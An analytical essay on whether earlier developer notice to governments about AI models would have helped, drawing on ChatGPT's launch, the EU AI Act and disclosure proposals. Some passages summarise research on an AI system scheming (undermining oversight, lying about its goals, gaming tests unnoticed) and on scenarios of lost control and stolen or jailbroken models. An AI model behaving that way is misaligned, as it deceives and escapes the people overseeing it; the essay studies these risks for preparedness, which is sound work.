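# When governments learn of AI advances at launch: would earlier notice have helped?

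## ChatGPT's launch and what it means for a government to be surprised

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, and anyone with a free account could use it. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from huge quantities of text which words tend to follow which. Such a model can draft a letter, summarise a court ruling or write computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

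Most governments learned of ChatGPT when the public did. Some officials and legislators later described this as a shock, and their accounts support the proposal that developers should tell governments what a model can do before launching it. How much that would help depends on what officials already knew and how long they would have needed to act, both of which vary by agency. Records from Australia, the United States and the European Union in the first six months after the launch are good enough to check whether governments were surprised.

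### The first six months

In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent its minister, Ed Husic, a briefing headed "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" to ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (Capital Brief, 2023) quotes the department's emails, which journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law. Officials justified the request by citing growing public awareness of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and media coverage of job security and academic cheating. In the published passages, they did not mention any new discovery about what the software could do.

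Husic turned to the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the prime minister. The council commissioned an expert report in February and received it in March. The experts had to assess the opportunities and risks of large language models over two, five and ten years and, according to Australia's Chief Scientist's *Rapid Response Information Report* (2023), list what other advanced economies had done since ChatGPT appeared. Brookes notes in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan* that federal AI initiatives had slowed over the previous two years, while generative AI rose to prominence. Eight months after the launch, ministers were still working out how to regulate the technology.

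Washington had done more beforehand. In October 2022 the White House published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and early in 2023 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a framework for managing AI risks. Yet people who advised the White House on AI told the CNN reporter Jeremy Diamond that they had worried about how little attention the subject was getting. The launch made AI a higher priority. Diamond reports in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that senior officials began to meet two or three times a week in the spring of 2023 under the new chief of staff, Jeff Zients. In early April an aide in the Oval Office had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song, which evidently delighted President Biden. When a reporter asked Biden on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains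 to be seen. Could be," according to Miller's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe*. In May he dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies.

Accounts differ on whether the government was surprised. One member of the National AI Advisory Committee told Diamond there had been a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office until the summer of 2022, said that ChatGPT gave the general public concerns that people who followed the field already had, and that Congress and the White House then stepped up their efforts. A December 2023 story in the Deccan Herald fits his account. Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had visited Washington for years to give legislators tutorials on AI, and usually a few congressional aides turned up.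 After ChatGPT, lawmakers packed the room. Clark has an interest in being heard, so the anecdote deserves some caution, but it suggests that general information about AI was available in Washington well before November 2022 and that few people sought it out.

### The rewriting of the EU's AI Act

The evidence that ChatGPT surprised governments is most mixed in Brussels, although surprise has become the standard account of what happened there. The European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021 after three years of consultation. It chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. A company would need certification to sell a system if the purpose it declared for that system was on a list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, school admissions or policing. The draft did not address general-purpose AI, so a system with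 no particular purpose fell outside these rules.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, noticed the gap early. He told reporters, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald, that he had sent back 20 pages of comments on the draft, and that its list of high-risk applications left out ChatGPT and most other AI systems. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of digital policy, still presented the proposal as "future-proof". When ChatGPT arrived nineteen months later, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act, said it had exposed a "blind spot".

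But two other institutions also write EU law, and one of them had acted by then. In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, the French Presidency proposed on 13 May 2022 to bring general-purpose AI within the Act. Delegates discussed the text four days later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Trade associations objected. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, which several industry groups signed, calls the French proposal a "fundamental departure" from the law's original aim. The Czech Presidency continued work on the draft, and on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send it to their ministers.

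The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) sets out the agreed text in full, including a separate title on general-purpose AI. The text defines a general-purpose system as one whose provider intends it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as question answering, translation and the generation of audio and video. Its definition of an AI system also names generative systems, and a recital adds that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who wrote or read those clauses must have known that general-purpose systems existed.

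The duties were limited. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this. Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The ministers adopted this text on 6 December, six days after the launch. The Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), repeats the plan for an implementing act and does not mention ChatGPT.

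The debate that followed was partly about whether anything needed to change. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported in March 2023 that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". A few days earlier, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, had told a parliamentary hearing that the Union would not regulate ChatGPT, "because it's a specific application", and that existing law already covered the concerns about data. Russell warned against rewriting legislation for the latest fad. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), which collects these remarks, also gives the plainest objection to the claim that ChatGPT broke the plan: member states were debating general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed as a product. Tudorache did not dispute this, but complained that they had postponed the problem by leaving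 the substance to an implementing act.

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on AI legislation published an open letter warning that AI progress was "faster and more unpredictable" than policy-makers around the world had anticipated (European Parliament members, "A call to action", 2023; Inquirer, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*, 2023). They promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large models that products like ChatGPT run on. On 11 May, two parliamentary committees voted for such rules by 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release, developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models "like GPT" would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content, take steps against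 illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Set side by side, the two texts show what ChatGPT changed in Brussels. The Council had aimed at systems that might end up in a high-risk use, and had postponed the details. The committees placed duties on the models themselves and wrote them directly into the law. That is a real change, and it came within six months of the launch, which is quick for Brussels. It does not follow that the drafters had lacked information in 2022. Tudorache had argued before the launch that the law must cover the new models, and had not yet carried the point. ChatGPT gave his side something that a confidential briefing from OpenAI could hardly have supplied, namely several months of headlines. (That last comparison is an inference. Nobody ran the experiment.)

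### Two kinds of surprise

On 24 April 2023 the Council's in-house Analysis and Research Team published *ChatGPT in the Public Sector*, a paper on whether civil servants should use the new chatbots. Its opinions are the authors' own and do not bind the Council. The team wrote that the success of tools like ChatGPT had "caught many by surprise", although large language models had been part of daily life for some time. Google had used such technology to support English-language searches since 2019. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the model ChatGPT descends from, in 2020, and by April 2023 GPT-3 was neither the largest nor the most accurate language model. In the team's view, ChatGPT stood out because OpenAI had tuned it with human feedback to hold a conversation and then made it free to use. By late February 2023 it was drawing more than 40 million visits a day.

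"The government was surprised" can therefore mean two different things. In a *capability surprise*, officials did not know that an AI system could do a certain thing. For example, an intelligence agency might learn on launch day that a new model can break into computer networks without human help. In an *uptake surprise*, officials knew, or could have known, what a system could do, but did not know how fast people would start using it. The team's paper describes an uptake surprise almost exactly, and the Australian briefing seems to describe one too, since it emphasizes public awareness and media coverage.

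The distinction between surprising capabilities and surprising uptake affects what a developer can put in a warning. A company has test results describing capabilities before launch, but it can only forecast how many people will sign up, and whether OpenAI itself foresaw the rush in November 2022 is a separate question. An agency may also need technical defences or new rules about a specific danger to deal with a surprising capability, but mostly guidance, staff and a telephone helpline to deal with surprising uptake.

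The line between them is not perfectly sharp. Making an old ability cheap and easy to use changes what ordinary people can do, even if experts could already do it. A fourteen-year-old who had never heard of GPT-3 could get a free essay from ChatGPT. An official who had read every technical paper on GPT-3 might still have missed that, and it would be pedantic to insist that she "knew the capability". The sensible test for a given case is whether a description of the model, without any prediction about its users, would have given the agency the information it needed.

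People can also be surprised by facts that are already public, and notice from a developer would not prevent that. Biden seems to have learned something about what ChatGPT could do from the Springsteen song in April 2023, so it may have been a small capability surprise for him, even though the software had been open to anyone for four months.

### What notice consists of

*Advance notice* is information about a model's capabilities that a developer gives a government before the public launch. Clark's tutorials in Washington do not count because he was teaching legislators about AI in general. Published research papers do not count either, however informative, and neither do leaks, which the developer did not choose to share.

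A year after ChatGPT's launch, the EU's negotiators came close to writing a duty of this kind into law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains a compromise between the two institutions' texts, which the Council's Presidency circulated that November. A developer would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model met either of two conditions. The first was high-impact capability, which the law would presume if training had taken more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). The second was reach, which it would presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union had access. Only the first could give warning before launch, because a company finishes training a model before it sells access to users. Even that was doubtful, because the draft's definition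 of a general-purpose model excluded research and development before release. Whether a duty to notify provides advance notice therefore depends on which event triggers it.

Notice also varies in depth. In a briefing, officials hear or read what the developer has found. With *pre-release access*, a government body may use or test the model itself before the public can. Two bodies exist largely for this purpose: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, and the centre for testing AI models in the US Commerce Department, known as CAISI until 2026 and as CAISSI since. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its new model is good at finding flaws in software. After a briefing, the ministry knows that there is a problem somewhere. With access, its testers can use the model to check the programs that hospitals run and list what needs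 repair. Access requires more from the government, which needs skilled testers, and more trust from the developer.

### Lead time and response time

*Lead time* is the time between when a government is notified and the public launch. *Response time* is how long an agency needs after a warning to put a working measure in place. The developer largely controls lead time. Response time depends on the agency's staff, its legal powers and the kind of measure it has in mind, and it varied widely in the first months after ChatGPT's launch.

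Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy around the start of April 2023, according to a report by Miller that FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, republished. The block came four months after the launch but required no new law, and some school authorities had barred the chatbot from their networks even earlier. The Australian experts wrote their report within weeks. The White House met with company leaders in May and had voluntary safety commitments about two months later, in July. The Council's plan for general-purpose AI was the slowest of these. It allowed up to 18 months for the implementing act, counted from the entry into force of a law that the institutions were still negotiating.

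The words "that works" matter in the definition, because a report is not a measure. Australia had its report in March 2023 but still had no rules eight months after the launch. Zients told Diamond that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks". Governments may produce briefings and reports that quickly, but legislatures seldom pass laws at that speed.

### The launches to compare

Most of the evidence about advance notice comes from five launches. The dates for the last two mark the start of restricted releases to selected organisations, so their launches are less clearly defined than ChatGPT's.

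| Launch | Date | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI |

### A question about something that did not happen

Earlier notice would have helped if the agency, told by the developer weeks or months before the launch, would have had a working measure in place that it in fact lacked.

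A little arithmetic makes the question more exact. Let L be the lead time and R the response time, and let D be the delay between the launch and the moment when the trouble arrives. An agency that starts work on launch day will be ready if R is no greater than D. With notice it will be ready if R is no greater than L + D. Notice therefore decides whether the agency is on time only where R lies between those two values:

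D < R ≤ L + D

An agency might need eight weeks to prepare for a problem that begins four weeks after launch. Six weeks' notice would give it ten weeks, which is enough, but two weeks' notice would leave it two weeks late. If it needed only three weeks, it could manage without notice, and if it needed two years, it would be late with any notice a company is likely to offer. Notice that is too short may still help if harm keeps accumulating, because the agency can act sooner. In the eight-week case, the agency would be four weeks late with no notice.

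The calculation depends on the notice containing something officials did not know, and on their beginning work the day they hear. Either assumption can easily fail. Husic's department sent its urgent briefing more than two months after ChatGPT's public launch, so it is hard to be confident that a private letter from OpenAI in October 2022 would have made it act sooner.

Studying ChatGPT's launch alone cannot settle whether earlier notice would have helped. It happened once, so we cannot observe what Australian officials would have done with a warning in October. Asking the people involved will not settle it either, because officials have a reason to say that nobody told them and companies have a reason to say that it was all public, and both may believe it. The remaining option is to compare cases. If an agency had the information and still did nothing, its problem was not a lack of information,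 whereas if another agency used a few weeks of early access to fix a weakness it would otherwise have left open, the extra time did help.

Comparing launches is an imperfect way to judge the value of notice, because launches differ in other ways too. Between 2022 and 2026 governments set up testing bodies and hired people who understand the models, so a better response to a later launch may be due more to the new staff than to the warning. Developers are also more likely to warn governments about models they consider dangerous, which officials would take seriously anyway. It helps to hold one factor constant, by following one government through several launches or comparing how schools and cyber agencies fared with the same model. Even then, any claim about what an agency would have done with earlier notice is an inference, and its strength depends on how close the comparison is.

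In October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act because they feared for their own start-ups. By then they knew what the technology could do and how many people wanted it. Because they opposed strict rules even with this knowledge, it is harder to argue that notice in the autumn of 2022 would have produced a stricter Act.

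## The view that earlier notice would have bought useful time

The researchers who have argued most fully for advance notice write little about ChatGPT. They have in mind models that could help someone break into a power grid or design a pathogen, so the surprise they want to prevent is a capability surprise. Their reasoning could apply to any launch, though: a company learns something about its model and tells the government, which uses the time to prepare. Anthropic's Jack Clark takes the same line in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), where he says that "the government has to know about this stuff". For the argument to succeed in a particular case, five things have to be true:

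1. The developer knew something about the model that the government did not.
2. It knew this early enough for a warning to leave useful lead time.
3. The agency that received the warning had something useful to do.
4. The agency would have done it.
5. Telling the agency would have cost less than the gain.

None of the advocates sets the argument out in this form, but they rely on all five premises, and if one is false for a given launch, the case for notice of that launch fails. To use an invented figure, if each premise were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the premises are probably linked, since an agency with a clear task is also more likely to act, and that would raise the chance.

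### What a company knows before it launches

Leading companies test their models before release for abilities that could help an attacker, and the results may stay inside the company for some time. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviews the laws and promises that covered such results. It finds that companies often shared information only at deployment, and that the rules seldom specified what to report or when. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published the accompanying safety document twelve weeks later, on 8 August. The EU's AI Act, by then law, kept the November 2023 draft's two-week limit for notifying the Commission, but Pistillo and Stix consider even that too slow.

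President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that even while the order was in force, companies did not have to run any particular test or report that a particular ability had emerged. Gaps like these make it plausible that a developer could know something important that officials did not, but they don't show that any developer did before a given launch.

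Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, want companies to report much sooner. They break a dangerous ability down into precursory capabilities, "simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible". For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires understanding how locks work and handling tools precisely. Those skills in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Because each skill depends on earlier ones, an observer who knows the sequence can tell roughly how close the thief is to emptying the vault.

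They then arrange the skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the early zones, the system can reason about itself and the fact that others can affect it. Later it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight, and later still it can lie about its goals during tests. In the last zone, it can game the tests without anyone noticing. A company would tell the government's AI testing institute as soon as its own tests detected any of these skills. The institute would guard the information more closely as a model moved through the zones, and would alert its counterparts in other countries.

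*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly recommends that a single, centralised project to build very advanced AI have a significant buffer between the abilities it must report and those that would make it pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes even earlier notice, with companies notifying the government before they begin to train a frontier model. Over time, the requirement could expand to a full risk assessment, and eventually to approval like that already required for rocket launches.

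The earlier the notice, however, the less it can contain. Before training, a company can only forecast what the model will do. When it detects the first precursor, it has a result, but that result may concern something like hand-eye coordination, which burglars share with surgeons and pianists. An institute that received every such result would have to work out which ones pointed to a dangerous ability. Abilities also may not arrive one at a time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that they "can emerge abruptly", and if a model passes through several zones between one test and the next, the early zones give no warning.

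### From a company's finding to a repaired system

The fullest account of how a warning would be passed on is a procedure called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, which a group of researchers proposed in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts. A *dual-use capability* is an ability useful for both attack and defense, such as finding flaws in software. The group adapted the procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the people who can fix it before telling the public.

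The process starts when a finder fills in a standard form with the tests, their results and the developer's plans for dealing with them. The finder would usually be the developer, whose staff run the tests, but could also be an outside evaluator, an independent security researcher or a government tester. The form leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use these commercial secrets to build a competing system.

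The report would go to a coordinator, a small office that the researchers would place inside the US government. Its staff would confirm what kind of danger the report describes, judge how urgent it is and send it to a standing working group for that danger. To judge urgency, the researchers suggest adapting a scheme that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, from tracking them to acting at once. Each working group would have a lead agency, tentatively CISA for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear ones. If hundreds of lives might be at stake, the matter would go up to the President and the National Security Council.

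The defenders are the members of the working group, which includes companies as well as agencies. They first check the finding. They can then use the new ability themselves to look for and repair weaknesses, ask the developer to restrict access or guard the model against theft, or warn allied governments.

In one of the group's hypothetical cases, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become far better at detecting and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer reports this to the coordinator, who informs CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in several sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a model of similar strength and attacks,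 with minimal effect.

The useful time in this scenario is longer than the lead time, because it lasts until someone hostile gets the ability by buying access, stealing the model or building another. The group states that the scheme depends on such people not knowing of the ability or not being able to get it. In its second hypothetical case, which concerns a tool for designing viruses, the researchers suppose that a much wider set of people could build something similar within six to twelve months. Defenders have that long to improve the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. In the earlier formula, a developer that restricts access at launch lengthens D, the delay before trouble arrives, in addition to any lead time it gave.

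In these stories every office does its job, but the researchers listed reasons why real ones might not. In 2024 the US government had no such coordinator, companies feared that officials would leak their secrets, and no agency clearly owned some of the newer dangers, such as deception by an AI system. The scheme would also miss much of what has surprised governments, because its working groups cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems that act beyond human control, but not schools or jobs. If OpenAI had sent in a report on ChatGPT in October 2022, it is hard to see which defender would have received it, though this is an inference, since the scheme did not exist.

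### What three months would buy

Advocates expect earlier notice to let governments act sooner after a launch. In a hypothetical case, an agency needs six months to put a working measure in place. If it hears about a model on launch day, it will be ready six months after the launch. If the developer gives it three months' notice and its staff start at once, it will be ready three months after the launch.

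Suppose the trouble starts two months after the launch and causes 100 incidents a month until the measure works. Without notice, people are exposed for four months and 400 incidents occur. With notice, they are exposed for one month and 100 occur. The notice prevents 300 incidents even though the agency is late in both cases.

This assumes that staff can do all their work from a briefing, but they often need the model itself. An agency that wants to know which programs a model can break into has to run the model on them. If all six months of work require the model, and the agency gets it only on launch day, it will be ready six months after launch whether or not it had three months' notice.

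Probably some of the work can start early. Say that two months of it (assigning staff, signing contracts, listing the systems to check) needs only a briefing, and that the remaining four months need the model. Let *a* be the first part and *b* the second. Let L be the lead time, as before, and let A be the time between pre-release access and the launch. The second part cannot begin until the staff have finished the first and have the model in hand, so the number of months between the launch and the agency's being ready is

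max(*a* − L, −A) + *b*

With three months' notice and access at launch, this comes to max(−1, 0) + 4 = 4. Access one month before the launch reduces it to 3. Access any earlier than that makes no further difference, because the staff will not finish preparing until a month before the launch.

| What the agency gets (invented figures) | Months from launch until it is ready |
|---|---|
| No notice | 6 |
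| Three months' notice; a briefing is enough for all the work | 3 |
| Three months' notice; all the work needs the model; access at launch | 6 |
| Three months' notice; four months of work need the model; access at launch | 4 |
| The same, with access one month before launch | 3 |

The proposal for the disclosure procedure seems to take this difficulty into account. It recommends that Congress pay for government testers who could run evaluations themselves, and that developers help agencies use the models for defence.

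### Launches that nobody can take back

When a launch is irreversible, a month of notice is no longer worth the same as a month's delay before trouble arrives. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three invented emergencies. In one, a company uses its model to speed up its own research, first two or three times over and then, with the next model, tenfold. The research moves too fast for the safety team to check, and the company loses control of the system. Some employees had seen this coming but did not know whom in government to tell. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while the company is still designing safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights over the objections of some of its scientists. Within a few months people find a cheap way around the safeguards,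 and the model makes biological weapons much easier to develop.

Once a model's weights are stolen or published, nobody can recall them. A government that learns of the model only then has lost its best options, such as forbidding the release or requiring stronger security. Those measures must be in place by launch, so D is zero and the test becomes R ≤ L, meaning the agency must act within the lead time. ChatGPT was different because people used it as an online service, which OpenAI could alter or withdraw.

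Wasil and colleagues proposed that officials regularly interview the companies' employees, place auditors inside the companies and run a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, so that the government would hear of such dangers in time. They also noted a loophole in the American reporting rules of 2024. A developer did not have to tell the government about a dangerous ability it noticed during ordinary work rather than in a formal safety test.

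*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the deadline even earlier. The paper, by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that one day wanted to slow or stop AI development would still be able to. Barnett argues that a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help to build one that could, is a problem as soon as it exists, because training leaves copies on many different chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Governments therefore have to track capabilities while companies are still developing their models. Barnett recommends compulsory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model "without government officials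 even knowing it existed".

This is a strong argument for telling governments early, but its purpose is to keep open the option of restraining AI, so it has little to do with whether a health ministry is ready on launch day. Barnett also acknowledges that benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, often miss important abilities, and that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and conservatively, but it seems just as fair to conclude that officials would have trouble knowing which reports to act on.

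### Whether agencies would act, and what it costs to tell them

The advocates are least confident about the people who would receive the warning. Wasil and colleagues describe a staffer who gets an alarming report and does not know whom to pass it to, or who passes it to a senior official who does not see why faster AI research would threaten national security. A *warning–response gap* occurs when an agency receives and understands a warning but does not act. The senior official fails at an earlier step, because he has not understood the warning.

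The proposed remedies are mostly administrative. Wasil and colleagues want an AI emergency office, written plans that name the events that trigger them, a clear division of duties among agencies, and regular drills. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments watch for risks during development, and says they "must also be able to respond timely". According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, states must know, well before a model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise.

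A government can do most of this without hearing from a developer, and all of it shortens response time. In the invented example, a plan and some drills that cut the work from six months to three would help as much as three months' notice. With both, the agency would be ready on launch day. An advocate of notice can accept this, since the two gains add together. But it means notice helps most at agencies that have already prepared, which may not be the ones that launches have surprised.

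There is a little evidence that specific information can move people to act when general alarm does not. US Representative Ted Lieu told POLITICO in 2024 that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate on, and that he would need to know what the threat or harm was. He was predicting his own conduct, so this is weak evidence.

Companies' worries about earlier notice are mostly about secrecy. A leak could expose trade secrets, and a test result that describes a new way to attack something is worth stealing. Rivals who learn how far a competitor has got may also hurry and neglect safety. Pistillo and Stix answer these worries largely by having companies report to the testing institutes, which do not compete with them and in most countries cannot punish them, so a company has less to fear from being frank. The institutes can also classify the most sensitive reports. The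 EU's AI Office does the work of a testing institute but also enforces the AI Act, so Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the two roles.

The financial cost of earlier notice looks small. The disclosure group estimated that a coordinating office of 15 people would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. If each incident in the invented example did $100,000 of damage, preventing 300 of them through notice would save $30 million, so one such warning every three years would more than pay for the office. That budget does not cover the defenders' own work or the damage that a leaked report could do.

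## The view that earlier notice would have changed little

The case for earlier notice assumes that the developer knows something officials do not, and that officials would act if they heard it. Sceptics can dispute the first assumption by arguing that the speed of ChatGPT's uptake surprised governments, and that OpenAI could not have warned them because it had not foreseen it either. They can dispute the second by arguing that governments seldom act on the warnings they receive. The first objection fits ChatGPT better than later launches, while the second, if correct, applies to nearly all of them.

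### The letter OpenAI could have sent

If OpenAI had written to education and labor ministries in October 2022, an accurate letter would have described a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3 and made better at conversation through human feedback. The chatbot wrote passable essays and computer code and sometimes made things up. An official who looked into it would have found that the underlying technology was years old, and would naturally have expected the chatbot to interest roughly the same people as GPT-3 had. Taking no action would therefore have been defensible.

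The letter would have lacked the number of users, which no laboratory test can supply. If OpenAI did not foresee the rush, its honest forecast would have been modest, and officials who trusted it might have relaxed. (This is an inference, since nobody sent such a letter.)

One weakness in this argument is that OpenAI, even without foreseeing the rush, knew before the launch that the chatbot would be free and that anyone could use it by typing into a box. A teacher told only those two facts might well have guessed what would happen to homework. But such a notice would have helped only if it had reached someone who thought about homework.

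The argument also weakens with each launch. After ChatGPT, officials knew that a good chatbot would attract many users. If a model can find flaws in software, the danger comes from what a few skilled people could do with it, and the developer can test that before release.

### Why good warnings go unused

Research on ignored warnings began with studies of war. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, showed that evidence of Japan's December 1941 attack was scattered among several US government agencies and that no one at the centre put it together. Signs that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia obscured some of it. Bureaucracy slowed some of the rest, and security rules kept some from people who could have used it.

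Wohlstetter called a clue to an adversary's action a signal, and irrelevant or misleading clues noise. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) she added that people forget the noise after the event, so the signals look far clearer in histories than they did at the time. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints that passage and parts of the foreword that Schelling, an economist, wrote for her book on Pearl Harbor. Schelling thought Washington had been unusually alert in 1941 but had "expected wrong". He wrote that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable and then see no need to consider it seriously.

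On this view, officials would have judged a notice about an AI model by the dangers they already had in mind. A general-purpose chatbot matched nothing on the European Commission's list of high-risk uses, so an official in Brussels could have fully understood a letter from OpenAI and still decided that it was someone else's responsibility.

But Japan was hiding its plans before Pearl Harbor, while a developer that gives notice is disclosing its own. A letter from the developer would make it much easier for officials to separate signal from noise, so Wohlstetter's research partly supports notice. Some ambiguity would remain, because companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do, and outside experts may disagree with them. The political scientist Richard Betts observed that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree.

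**False alarms.** *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) also gives an example of how a false alarm can weaken later warnings. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. The account is second-hand, from a personal communication to Betts by another scholar, Michael Handel. A footnote credits the historian Avi Shlaim with a related point, that a warning looks mistaken if it leads the attacker to call off the attack. Similarly, an agency that repaired its software after a notice from a developer might see no attack and conclude that it had wasted its money.

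AI notices could produce many false alarms. The researchers who proposed the disclosure procedure for dual-use capabilities expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. Suppose 500 arrive and five of them need urgent action. The coordinating office spots four of the five, and it wrongly raises the alarm over 5 per cent of the other 495, or about 25. Of its 29 alarms, only four are real, which is about one in seven. In general, if *q* is the share of reports that matter, *s* the share of those that the office spots and *f* the share of harmless reports that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

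*sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Because *q* is small, even a careful office raises mostly false alarms. Halving *f* in this example would increase the share of real alarms to about one in four. Stricter screening would remove more false alarms, but the office would probably also miss more of the reports that matter. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) raises the same difficulty about the thresholds that companies set for their models. Thresholds that trip too easily damage credibility and create pressure to relax them, while thresholds that trip too late let harm build up unseen.

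In his foreword, Schelling lists many ordinary ways a government can be surprised. Responsibility may be "so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost", or everyone may assume somebody else is handling a contingency. A notice about ChatGPT seems most likely to have been lost in this way. The developer would probably have written to the technology ministry, which doesn't run schools and would have had to work out which other bodies to tell.

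Betts doubted that reorganisation would prevent intelligence failures. After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed six changes to their intelligence system, including a special adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts notes that each had an American equivalent, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. He argued that such reforms tend to decay with time. This is evidence against relying on a coordinating office alone, but weaker evidence against having one, since nobody knows how American intelligence would have done without those bodies.

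Betts blamed leaders more than analysts. Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence* quotes him as writing that the most crucial mistakes have most often been made "by the decision makers". Leaders often dismiss correct estimates. They also have very little time. Even as a low-level staff member of the US National Security Council, a job he held briefly, Betts never managed to read all the intelligence analyses that bore on his work.

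Clear warnings have sometimes made little difference. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American intelligence gave unambiguous warnings of all three, but presidents and defence officials largely failed to take them in because they did not suit other policies those leaders were pursuing.

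Diplomats found the same pattern in civil wars and massacres. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, offer an explanation for why even sensible leaders might not act on a warning. Leaders who accept a warning have to choose a response, and the options are often costly and unpopular, so it is more comfortable to find the warning unclear. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Preventing Deadly Conflict*, the trouble with large-scale violence is that "we often do not act", not that we are ignorant of it.

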